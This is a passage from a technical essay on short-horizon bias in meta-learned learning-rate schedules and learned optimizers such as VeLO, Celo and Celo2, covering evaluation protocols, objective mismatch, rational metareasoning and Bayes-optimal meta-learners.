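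*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used such scores to tune the discount while the agent learned. The agent updates its weights on one sample of experience using the current discount. The method then scores the updated agent on a second sample, using a fixed reference discount so that the meta-learner can't improve the score by changing how it is calculated. The meta-gradient is the derivative of this score with respect to the discount used in the update. On 57 Atari games, the method achieved the best results of its time.

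A value estimate extends the horizon in the game, but not in training. It predicts the rewards the agent would collect if it kept behaving as it does now, and doesn't account for how much the agent will improve after another thousand updates. Short-horizon bias concerns those later updates. Xu and colleagues account for earlier updates by keeping a decaying trace of how past updates depended on the discount. They also allow the trace to decay immediately, so that only the latest update counts, and suggest that this may often be enough.

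A short horizon can discourage exploration, because random actions usually lower the reward now and help only after the agent has learned from them. When Flennerhag and colleagues removed the exploration bonus from the meta-objective, ordinary meta-gradients failed in the grid world because meta-training became too greedy. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most work that tunes an agent during a single lifetime differentiates through only one update, although some multi-step versions have performed better.

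In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) learned the whole learning rule instead of tuning a few settings. A neural network, the meta-network, receives an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent minimizes. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient was computed from estimates of their performance. Memory was a serious constraint even at this scale, so the group used recursive checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate states instead of storing them, and several other memory-saving methods.

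The rule was first meta-trained on the 57 Atari games. It then performed well on two collections of unseen games, and adding those collections to meta-training produced a stronger rule. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it. This is encouraging, because a severe preference for quick gains should have hurt performance in longer training. But beating hand-designed rules doesn't show that the horizon was long enough, since a somewhat biased rule could still outperform them. Measuring the bias would require meta-training the same network with several unroll lengths.

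### Penalizing change

Amortized proximal optimization (APO), which Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, looks only one step ahead. Its meta-objective has three parts. If $w'$ is the model after one update on a batch $B$, the score is

$$Q = \ell_B(w') + \lambda_F\,D_F(w', w) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\,\|w'-w\|^2$$

The first term is the loss on the same batch that produced the update. $D_F$ measures how much the model's predictions change on other examples, and the last term measures how far the weights move. The constants $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_W$ set the strength of the two penalties. The aim is to fit the current batch without undoing what the model learned from earlier ones.

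One might expect the penalties to prevent short-horizon bias, but they discourage large steps, so on their own they would make it worse. Bae and colleagues credit the first term instead. In the noisy quadratic, a step moves the weights straight towards the minimum of its own batch, so measuring the loss on that batch never reveals the harm done by noise. With only the penalty on weights, written $\lambda$, the best learning rate is

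$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_i h_i^2\,(h_i+\lambda)(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}$$

The greedy formula has only $A_i$ in the numerator, so its rate falls towards zero as the weights approach the minimum. With the changed objective, the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate for a single direction is always $1/(h+\lambda)$. In the two-direction example with $\lambda=1$, this rate stays close to 0.5 for the whole run, while the greedy rate falls to 0.014.

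An ablation supports this explanation. Bae and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and kept the penalties, but measured the loss on a different batch. The learning rate fell rapidly and progress stalled. When they used the same batch, the learning rate followed a reasonable schedule. The penalties are still necessary. When Wu and colleagues used a single batch for a five-step lookahead without penalties, their learning rates became unstably large.

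APO beat the best constant learning rate in all 16 combinations of optimizer, network and data set in the main comparison. It beat a hand-designed schedule with sudden drops in about a quarter of them. With SGD and momentum, the test accuracies were:

| Network and data | Best constant rate | Hand-designed decay | APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 89.40% | 93.34% | 92.75% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 92.99% | 95.08% | 94.47% |
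| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.46% | 95.98% | 95.50% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.81% | 81.01% | 79.33% |

Most of the learned schedules rose sharply at first and then declined gradually. The formula for the quadratic doesn't predict that decline, so it probably comes from something the model leaves out, such as a change in curvature during training.

These results do not show that one step is a long enough horizon, because Bae and colleagues used information about the long run to choose the penalty strength $\lambda_F$. They compared validation accuracy across training runs of 200 or 400 passes through the data. APO replaces the search for a schedule with a search for one constant, which is useful for tuning a single network. A designer who used the same objective to train a learned optimizer would have to hope that the constant also suited new problems.

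### Preconditioning and large batches

The theorems of Wu and colleagues suggest two remedies, a good preconditioner and larger batches. They name K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales its updates with an estimate of the curvature, as a candidate preconditioner, but leave open whether it would work.

In the noisy quadratic, preconditioning works even better than their theorem requires. Suppose that the preconditioner divides each direction's update by its curvature. Every distance then shrinks by the same factor, $1-\alpha$, and the excess loss $E$ follows

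$$E' = (1-\alpha)^2 E + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i h_i\sigma_i^2$$

A single number again describes the run, so the greedy schedule is optimal even if the noise is not equal in all directions. The next table gives the excess loss after 1,000 steps for each remedy in the two-direction example. Both directions still contribute 0.5 to the starting loss.

| Change | Greedy | Hold at 1, then decay |
|---|---|---|
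| None (curvatures differ by a factor of 100) | 0.343 | 0.005 |
| Preconditioner reduces the factor to 10 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Preconditioner makes curvatures equal | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Batch 100 times as large | 0.013 | 0.00005 |

Even a rough preconditioner removes most of the harm from short-horizon bias. With the larger batch, which processes 100 times as much data per step, the greedy run improves by a factor of about 25 and the late-decay run by a factor of 100, so the ratio between them grows. Larger batches reduce the absolute harm from the bias, but the greedy schedule still performs poorly compared with late decay.

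Evidence from real networks is indirect. Bae and colleagues also used APO to learn a preconditioner structured like K-FAC's. Its accuracy on image classification was competitive with SGD and K-FAC, but every optimizer followed a hand-set schedule that cut the learning rate by a factor of five at three points, so these tests can't show whether preconditioning makes a greedy schedule safe. In a German-to-English translation task, they kept the learning rate fixed after warmup, and the learned preconditioner scored 34.62 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 34.60 for AdamW with a decaying rate. The preconditioner could still change the size of the updates, so a one-step objective did control the effective learning rate, which did not collapse. But that objective measured the loss on the same batch, and using the same batch had already prevented a collapse without a preconditioner.

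The ImageNet results of Huang and colleagues also support this view. With the same short-run recipe, Celo2 did far better than the small per-weight network on the vision transformer. Its whole-matrix updates may even out the curvature, but the two optimizers differ in other ways, and both used a hand-set schedule. A direct test would meta-train a learning-rate schedule at several horizons, with and without a preconditioner and at several batch sizes, then use each schedule for a full run. If Wu's group is right, the gap between schedules meta-trained at short and long horizons should shrink as the preconditioner improves.

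## Judging an optimizer on runs longer than its training

A test that stops too early can favour the worse optimizer, as in the two-direction example, where the greedy schedule led for 900 steps. So even after choosing an estimator, a run length and an objective, a designer has to test the learned optimizer on runs much longer than those in meta-training.

### A protocol for long runs

The natural unit for measuring run length is the longest complete run in meta-training. If those runs lasted up to 2,000 steps and were split into segments of 50, the unit is 2,000 steps.

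1. Train for 1, 5 and 25 units, here 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps. Start each run from fresh weights and tell the optimizer the planned length if it takes one. A 50,000-step run stopped at step 10,000 is no substitute, because its schedule is only a fifth of the way through.
2. Compare the result with strong hand-designed optimizers, such as AdamW and Muon. Tune their learning rates and schedules separately at each length.
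3. Give every optimizer the same number of tuning runs. If the learned optimizer has no settings to tune, compare it with baselines at their default settings as well as with tuned ones.
4. Use at least three random seeds, and report runs that diverge instead of dropping them.
5. Record the loss partway through as well as at the end, along with validation results, time per step and memory.
6. Count the cost of meta-training, and estimate how many uses would repay it.

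Short-horizon bias should appear as an early lead at every length and a final deficit that grows as the runs get longer.

Tuned schedules matter because a schedule alone can look like a large advance. In the two-direction example, SGD reaches an excess loss of 0.005 in 1,000 steps with late decay, but needs about 19,500 with the best constant rate. Late decay would count as a nearly twentyfold speedup over the constant rate, although both runs use the same update rule.

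The three lengths add up to 31 times the longest meta-training run for each seed, not counting any tuning. That is 62,000 steps if meta-training used runs of up to 2,000 steps, and 6.2 million if it used runs of up to 200,000. Meta-training on longer runs therefore means that testing beyond them takes more compute.

Losses on different tasks have different scales, so a designer also needs a way to combine them. *Celo* divides the final loss of a tuned Adam run by that of the optimizer under test, so a score above 1 beats Adam. It then drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives the interquartile mean. Because this leaves out the worst runs, the paper also reports the optimality gap, the average shortfall below 1 when every score above 1 counts as 1. For scores of 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2, the interquartile mean is 1.15, and the optimality gap is 0.2,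 all of it due to the last run.

### Horizon, task or model size

A long run on a new task with a large model changes three things at once. To find out which one causes a failure, a designer can vary them separately:

| Test | Task | Model | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | From meta-training | Same size | 1 unit |
| Horizon | From meta-training | Same size | 5 and 25 units |
| New task | New | Same size | 1 unit |
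| Larger model | From meta-training | Larger | 1 unit |
| Realistic use | New | Larger | 25 units |

If only the last test fails, the changes interact, and the designer can undo them one at a time. The horizon test needs a task hard enough that the tuned baseline is still improving at 25 units. A tiny classifier may have nothing left to learn after 2,000 steps, so a bad late schedule would do no visible harm. Longer runs on a small data set also lead to overfitting, so the training loss, or a supply of fresh data, gives a clearer result than validation accuracy.

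One sign of horizon failure requires no baseline. If the final training loss rises when the planned run is longer but the task, model and batch size are the same, the optimizer is wasting the extra steps or doing damage with them.

### VeLO's long runs

VeLO is the most compute-intensive attempt to avoid the bias by meta-training on long runs. Metz and colleagues first used runs of 200 to 20,000 steps and later raised the limit to 200,000. They used ES on complete runs, with the final loss as the objective. VeLO takes the completed fraction of the run as an input, so the user must specify the total number of steps in advance. This worked as intended at moderate lengths. When the planned length varied from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped steeply just before the end of each run.

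The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one accelerator. Metz and colleagues measured how many steps Adam would need to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. VeLO was faster than Adam on every task, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than sixteen times as fast on 14 percent. The Adam baseline used 15 trials that varied only the learning rate, so some of this speedup may come from VeLO's schedule. A stronger baseline, NAdamW, used 1,000 trials per task and included cosine schedules in its search. With a single run per task, VeLO still beat it on more than 85 percent of the tasks.

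VeLO's results on VeLOdrome are strong, but the tasks resemble those in meta-training and the 10,000-step runs are far shorter than the 200,000-step limit. They therefore provide little evidence about how VeLO performs near or beyond that limit. The best evidence comes from training a graph network to predict the energies of crystals. VeLO was far more effective than the tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps and beyond, it did worse than the baseline, and its performance also declined in absolute terms. Since only the run length changed, the longer horizon appears to have caused the failure.

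The failure began at the upper end of the meta-training range. A likely reason is that very long runs were rare. Under log-uniform sampling between 200 and 200,000 steps, only about 4 percent of runs last longer than 150,000 steps. In a separate image-classification test, Metz and colleagues worked around the limit by increasing the batch size, so that the longest training jobs took fewer steps.

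The causes of VeLO's failures on large models are less certain. It fell behind tuned Adam on a vision transformer with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline that used a quarter of the batch size. Few meta-training tasks had even 25 million parameters, so model size is the most obvious possible cause, but these tests did not hold everything else constant.

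Metz and colleagues also tested four ways of extending a finished VeLO run, dividing 20,000 steps between two runs on each of 620 tasks. Simply carrying on past the planned end was the worst of the four in 52 percent of cases. Keeping the optimizer's memory and raising the planned total was the best in 49 percent, but a single run planned for 20,000 steps from the start beat that method slightly more often than not. This is another reason to plan each test run at its full length.

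Meta-training VeLO took four thousand TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. If VeLO replaces 15 one-hour tuning runs on a small problem with one, it saves 14 chip-hours, so it would have to do this on more than 200,000 such problems to save as much compute as its meta-training used. With large models it would reach that total much sooner, but VeLO was least reliable on them.

### The 2023 re-evaluation

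Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four workloads from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The workloads were predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and predicting properties of molecules with a graph network (OGBG). They ran VeLO and five hand-designed optimizers three times each. The baselines used default settings without tuning, which matches the claim that VeLO needs none.

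With equal numbers of steps, the losses were:

| Workload | Steps | VeLO, training | Best baseline, training | VeLO, validation | Best baseline, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 7,000 | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| FastMRI | 36,000 | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 150,000 | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.502 | 1.635 |
| OGBG | 80,000 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

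VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four workloads and the lowest validation loss on another. The best baseline varies from column to column, so comparing VeLO with the best one in each column favors the baselines. But plain Adam had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four workloads.

Rezk and colleagues also measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target, using a score in which 1 means fastest on every workload. On training targets, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. On validation targets, VeLO scored 0.71, ahead of NAdamW at 0.49 and Adam at 0.24. They suggest that VeLO's weaker training performance may have helped it on validation targets, because several workloads overfit.

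Their third finding was that VeLO has a setting that needs tuning after all, the planned number of steps. When they set it to 75 percent of the steps the time limit allowed, VeLO reached the training target on Criteo but missed it on OGBG. At 100 percent, it reached the target on OGBG but missed it on Criteo.

This last criticism is only partly fair. The study's Adam baseline also needed a planned length for its cosine schedule, which Rezk and colleagues set to 75 percent of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. The targets were levels that the best optimizer had reached after three quarters of the allowed time, so an optimizer that improves most at the end will tend to miss them even if its final loss is good. The losses in the table don't have this problem because they come from the end of each run.

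The two studies differ on where VeLO is weak. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of six workloads, including ResNet-50, and lost only on OGBG. In the re-evaluation, VeLO reached a lower training loss than Adam on OGBG but clearly lost on ResNet-50. The Adam settings differed, and Rezk and colleagues think their default decay schedule may have been better than what the 20 trials found, in which case the baseline's schedule was enough to reverse the result.

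These results do not settle whether VeLO's horizon was long enough, because every run in the re-evaluation was shorter than 200,000 steps. VeLO's largest deficit in training loss came on the longest run, as one would expect if its horizon were too short, but the four workloads also differ in data, model and loss. Running the same ResNet-50 at several planned lengths would show whether the deficit comes from run length or from these other differences. The re-evaluation does show that VeLO's large speedups did not carry over to these four tasks, even against untuned baselines.

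### A learned schedule on top of a learned rule

*Celo* splits the optimizer into two parts. A small per-weight network computes the updates, and a recurrent network, the scheduler, multiplies all of them by a single number. The scheduler takes the loss and the progress of training as inputs. Meta-training first fits the per-weight network, then freezes it and fits the scheduler. Both stages together take 24 GPU-hours on four small image tasks, with runs of up to 2,000 steps.

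On 17 new tasks, each with three seeds, the interquartile mean for final loss was 1.20. Without the scheduler it was 0.99, about the same as tuned Adam, so the entire advantage came from the learned schedule. Training both parts together instead of in two stages gave 0.89. VeLO scored 1.41 on the same tasks, but its meta-training had covered similar ones.

All of these runs lasted 2,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in meta-training, so they test generalization to new tasks but not to longer runs. In a separate test, *Celo* meta-trained optimizers with limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps, then ran them for 10,000 steps. Performance improved with more meta-training, and the version with the 5,000-step limit scored 1.85, compared with 0.34 for a small version of VeLO with the same limit. Celo can clearly handle runs twice as long as those in its meta-training, but this is a mild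 test.

On larger tasks from the MLCommons benchmark, the complete optimizer was unstable. The same scheduler combined with Adam's update rule trained these models successfully, although its final validation results fell short of tuned baselines. The learned schedule transferred better than the learned rule, which is surprising if one expects short-horizon bias to harm the schedule first. The scheduler may have avoided the worst of the bias because it uses progress through the run instead of a raw step count. When the planned length of a vision task changed, the scheduler changed its warmup and decay too.

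### Celo2 and the user's schedule

Moudgil and colleagues drew a different conclusion from Celo's failure. They blamed the attempt to learn a schedule along with the rule, and in Celo2 they removed the scheduler and left the learning rate to the user. They also changed the rule. For each group of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix, the network proposes an update $d_t$, and the optimizer rescales it to a fixed size:

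$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\left(\frac{d_t}{\mathrm{rms}(d_t)} + \lambda w_t\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}$ is the root mean square of the entries, $\alpha_t$ is the user's learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Suppose the network proposes changes of 0.3 and 0.4 to two weights early in a run, and 0.03 and 0.04 later. After rescaling, both proposals become about 0.85 and 1.13. The rescaling therefore removes any gradual reduction the network has learned to make in the overall size of its updates.

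For weight matrices, Celo2 adds Muon's orthogonalization step, which makes an update about equally strong in all the directions it covers. This limits how much the rule can favour some directions over others within a matrix. The paper's code also doesn't pass the step count to the network, so the rule has few ways left to produce a premature decay.

Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours, again with runs of at most 2,000 steps. The most demanding test of run length was training a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times that limit. Celo2 beat tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. All the optimizers began to overfit at around 66 percent accuracy, which makes the end of the run harder to interpret. Celo2 also remained competitive with AdamW in later ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the Celo2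 paper.

Celo2 also beat AdamW and VeLO on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as the problems Celo2 was meta-trained on. This tests model size far more than run length. With 10 training tokens per parameter and about a million tokens per step, the run lasted roughly 12,400 steps, or six times the meta-training limit. The runs for the smaller language models lasted under 5,000 steps.

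The comparison between Celo2 and AdamW was reasonably fair. On ImageNet, both optimizers were tuned over the same range of learning rates, and on language models AdamW started from settings that others had found with larger searches. VeLO was run once without tuning, as it was designed to be. Celo2 saves almost all the compute of meta-training, but it needed a sweep over seven learning rates for each new problem. The best rate fell from 0.000464 for 30 million parameters to 0.00002 for 1.3 billion.

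### Whether Celo2 overcomes the bias

Celo2 avoids short-horizon bias in the learning-rate schedule by letting the user set it. In its tests, the user knew how long the run would be and supplied a cosine decay. Celo2's success at 50,000 steps is good evidence that a learned update rule can remain useful far beyond its meta-training horizon. Because the schedule was not learned, the result is not evidence that meta-training on 2,000 steps can produce a good schedule for 50,000.

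It is also unclear how much the learned part contributes. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a variant of Celo2 that differs only in orthogonalizing the output of the learned network instead of the momentum. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for the variant. A gap of 0.0005 means little without repeated runs. On this task at least, the hand-designed parts seem to account for most of the performance, and they have no meta-training horizon for a longer run to exceed.

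The results also don't show that the learned scheduler made the original Celo unstable. Celo's scheduler worked with Adam, so the unnormalized update rule is at least as likely a cause. Combining Celo's scheduler with Celo2's update rule would test this directly.

Two further experiments would show where the bias remains. The first would meta-train Celo2's update rule on runs of up to 200, 2,000 and 20,000 steps, then tune the learning rate and schedule for each version on a 50,000-step run. Equal final losses would mean that the horizon no longer matters for the update rule. Huang and colleagues' ELO recipe improved Celo2 only slightly on ImageNet but substantially on language models, and it combined exposure to later stages of training with imitation of Muon, so neither result shows the effect of the horizon alone. The second experiment would replace the hand-set decay with a learned scheduler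 and repeat the comparison. If the versions trained on shorter runs still decayed the learning rate too early, the bias would remain in the schedule, which Celo2 leaves to the user.

### Rewriting the optimizer during the run

A recent alternative avoids meta-training on unrolls. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, monitor a single training run and rewrite the optimizer's source code during it. The agent can change the schedule, respond to a sudden rise in the loss or give different parts of the model different update rules. It keeps nothing from one run to the next.

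The clearest test used a small language model for Amharic, scored in bits per sentence on unseen text, where lower is better:

| Method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| Agent, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with a tuned learning rate | 80.89 |
| Agent, starting from the tuned recipe | 80.73 |

In one run, the agent achieved about 90% of the improvement from a learning-rate sweep. Starting from the tuned recipe, it added a little more. It also beat the official recipes for two image generators, and matched or beat the best of five borrowed recipes for a 162-million-parameter GPT trained on new languages or with a smaller batch.

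An agent of this kind has no short meta-objective to overfit, but it can still be short-sighted. It decides when to lower the learning rate from the losses so far, and in the noisy quadratic those losses can strongly favour an early decay. The GPT tests in new settings lasted between 3,000 and 13,000 updates, so they don't establish how the agent performs on long runs. The agent needs no meta-training, but every run uses language-model tokens, and a fair comparison would weigh these against the extra training runs that a sweep requires.

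## The stated objective and the intended one

When a learned optimizer performs poorly on a long run, its designer has to decide whether to change the objective, the gradient estimator or the training problems. The model's high loss rarely identifies the cause, because a short horizon, a truncated gradient and poor transfer can all produce it.

### Three gaps between goal and result

Designers want a good model at the end of a real run, say 50,000 steps on ImageNet. The meta-objective they write down may be the average loss over runs of up to 2,000 steps on small image tasks. Meta-training then follows the gradient of a third quantity, such as the loss of each segment taken on its own. Each of these objectives can differ from the next, and the finished optimizer may fail to minimize the third one on a new run.

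| Gap | Lies between | Typical causes | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective gap | The goal and the stated meta-objective | Short horizon, average loss in place of final loss | The horizon or the objective |
| Gradient gap | The stated meta-objective and the quantity whose gradient meta-training follows | Truncation, smoothing, hysteresis | The estimator |
| Transfer gap | That quantity and the optimizer's behaviour on new runs | New tasks, larger models, unfinished meta-training | The training problems or the number of meta-updates |

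Flennerhag and colleagues write that most meta-learning assumes an update rule that performs well after $K$ steps will also perform well for the rest of the learner's lifetime. Short-horizon bias appears when this assumption is false. They distinguish it from another kind of short-sightedness, in which the objective measures only the result after $K$ steps and not the path to it. Both problems are part of the objective gap.

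An optimizer can fail in two ways when it runs past its training horizon. The first is a transfer failure, in which it does something that meta-training never rewarded, like the optimizer of Metz and colleagues that diverged after 10,000 steps. The second comes from a wrong objective. The optimizer transfers well and keeps doing what meta-training rewarded, such as keeping the learning rate low, when the longer run requires something else.

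### Faithful optimization of the wrong target

On this second account, meta-training works correctly. It finds an optimizer that does well on the objective the designer stated but poorly on the one the designer intended.

In the earlier example with a steep, noisy direction and a shallow, noiseless one, suppose the designer plans to hold one learning rate for 900 steps and then decay it over the next 100, following the greedy rule for the steep direction. But meta-training scores the rate by the expected loss after only ten steps. The rate starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0.18, which is close to the best rate for the ten-step objective.

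| Learning rate | Excess loss after 10 steps (stated) | Excess loss at step 1,000 (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.0049 |
| 0.25 | 0.548 | 0.0099 |
| 0.18 | 0.540 | 0.0232 |

The problem is the same in both columns and the meta-gradient can be exact, so the failure comes only from the objective. Going from 0.25 to 0.18 improves the stated objective by 1.5 percent but more than doubles the final loss, so a designer would get a better model by stopping at 0.25 than by fully optimizing the stated objective.

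The best support for this account is Wu and colleagues' warning that better meta-optimization would make the resulting training runs worse. If the objective were sound and meta-training merely fell short of it, more meta-training should help. Wu and colleagues add that anyone who relies on weak meta-training to get good results is indirectly tuning the learning rate by hand, through the meta-optimizer's settings.

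Whether a short horizon is a mistake depends on the goal. Wu and colleagues note that short-horizon bias is by definition not an issue in few-shot learning, because the model has to adapt to a new task within a few steps.

### Testing the rival explanations

Incomplete meta-training can't explain the results of the horizon sweep on the digit classifier, because Wu's group took the schedules from maps of the meta-objective. Meta-training had difficulty at only one horizon, 20,000 steps, and that horizon gave the best final loss, the opposite of what incomplete meta-training would predict. A faulty gradient estimator can't explain the results either, because reading the maps requires no gradient.

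A faulty estimator does explain the similar drift towards small learning rates that Metz and colleagues saw with short segments in 2019. Their objective covered the whole run, so optimizing it correctly would have raised the rate.

Failure to generalize is harder to rule out. The schedule was a formula fitted over 100 steps, but it also set the learning rate for the next 19,900, whose rates the 100-step objective didn't constrain. Some of the damage may come from extrapolating the formula. However, the rates also collapsed in the experiments that adapted them during training, which avoided this extrapolation because each fitted rate applied for only ten steps.

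The evidence is weaker for learned optimizers. In 2020, Chen and colleagues found that extra meta-training often made their optimizers worse on long runs. Faithful optimization of the stated objective would explain this, but so would truncation bias from their 20-step segments.

One experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A designer would meta-train a single architecture on short runs, save copies along the way, and score each copy on the stated objective, on full-length runs of the training problems, and on full-length runs of new problems. Each explanation predicts a different trend in these scores as meta-training continues.

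| Explanation | Stated objective | Full runs, training problems | Full runs, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful optimization of a short objective | Improves | Get worse | Get worse |
| Incomplete meta-training | Improves | Improve | Improve |
| Faulty estimator | Stalls or gets worse | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Poor transfer to new problems | Improves | Improve | Stall or get worse |

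An optimizer that extrapolates badly past its training horizon could also produce the pattern in the top row. To check for this, the designer could meta-train a second version on full-length runs and compare the two versions' effective learning rates within the short horizon, which both were trained on. The objective is the cause if the short-horizon version already takes smaller steps there, while poor extrapolation is the cause if the two versions differ only after the horizon.

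Until someone runs this experiment, the case for faithful optimization is strong for learning-rate schedules and only plausible for learned optimizers.

### Computations that pay off only in pairs

The theory of rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald developed around 1990, deals with a similar problem. An agent choosing a move in a game can simulate more continuations before it acts, but each simulation takes time, so the agent has to decide which computations are worth the time and when to stop.

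The standard definition of a computation's value, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent carries out the computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing. Finding the optimal continuation is usually too hard, so Russell and Wefald made two simplifying assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single computations and never plans a sequence. Under the single-step assumption, it values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the resulting rule the myopic policy and show that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

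A small case shows how. One option succeeds 70 percent of the time. The success rate of the other is unknown and could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations of the unknown option, the agent's estimate of its success rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The estimate starts at 0.5, below the known option's 0.7, so the agent prefers the known option. One simulated success raises the estimate only to 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.33. Since no single simulation can change the decision, the myopic policy assigns simulation a value of zero and stops at once, however little computation it takes.

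Two successes, though, raise the estimate to 0.75, and the agent switches. This happens with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23=\frac13$ and improves the decision by 0.05, an average gain of 0.0167. An agent that simulates again only after a success runs 1.5 simulations on average, so this plan is worthwhile whenever each simulation subtracts less than about 0.011 from the agent's reward. Longer plans can gain more, up to the 0.045 average gain from knowing the success rate exactly.

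Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy goes on computing whenever the myopic policy would, so the myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. They also found that the myopic policy is right to stop if it would also stop in every situation that further computing could lead to. In the example, the optimal policy therefore never runs more than 207 simulations when each costs 0.001.

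They then compared several policies on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. As the penalty for each simulation fell, the myopic policy stopped improving, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" policy did best. It plans any number of simulations ahead but assumes they will all test the same option, which keeps the planning tractable.

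The greedy learning-rate schedule has the same flaw as the myopic policy: it ignores what the next step makes possible later. But a single simulation in the example gains nothing, whereas a single high-rate step gains a little in the shallow direction and loses more to noise in the steep one.

### Optimal behaviour up to the horizon

If short-horizon bias is faithful optimization, successful meta-training should produce whatever its objective specifies, including the cutoff. Research on agents with memory supports this. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider a recurrent network that faces a new task in every episode without being told which one. They argue that a network that minimizes its average loss over such episodes must behave like a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with the right prior probabilities for the tasks, updates them on the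 evidence and acts optimally on the result.

Predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias is the simplest case. If every bias is equally likely, the way to minimize average loss is to predict heads with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ heads in $n$ flips, the same formula as in the simulation example. Meta-training on many coins finds this rule without anyone programming it, because the rule minimizes that loss.

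In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of reward. They trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps, and the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian solution. The networks' internal states also corresponded closely to the Bayesian summaries of the evidence, though they seemed to store more than necessary, such as the order of past observations.

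This optimality holds only up to the horizon. Ortega and colleagues define the value of an action as the expected sum of rewards up to step $T$, so information that would increase rewards only after $T$ has no value to the agent.

Suppose the two options from the metareasoning example are slot machines, and every try is now real, paying 1 for a success and nothing for a failure. With ten pulls or fewer, the best policy is to use the known machine every time. With eleven or more, it is better to start with the unknown one. An agent meta-trained on ten-pull episodes should therefore learn never to try the unknown machine, which is the best policy for episodes of that length. Over 1,000 pulls, the same policy would give up most of the 0.045 per pull that the agent could gain on average from knowing how good the unknown machine is.

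What such an agent would do after its tenth pull depends on how well the network generalizes. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about any sequence longer than those in training. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues, trained on 20-step episodes, still behaved well in 30-step episodes, but this is a mild test. The theory also assumes that meta-training finds the minimum of its objective, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It is more realistic for a two-armed bandit than for an optimizer that has to train many kinds of network.

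Other features of the objective carry over to the agent in the same way, so a designer who wants a cautious or patient agent has to build that into the objective. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to risk because its objective contains only the average return, and it treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. The paper changes the meta-training procedure to produce agents that respond to both risk and unknown odds.

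### Outer loops that lengthen the horizon

A short-sighted learner can also become far-sighted without any change to its reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
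| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The designers in this test want an agent that considers only the current reward, so they set the weight on future rewards to zero. Agents trained this way with an ordinary learning algorithm almost always defected, as intended.

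Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. This outer loop trains several agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and adjusts their learning rates. Many of the agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cooperate hidden because it had been there from the start, but the original algorithm could not respond to it.

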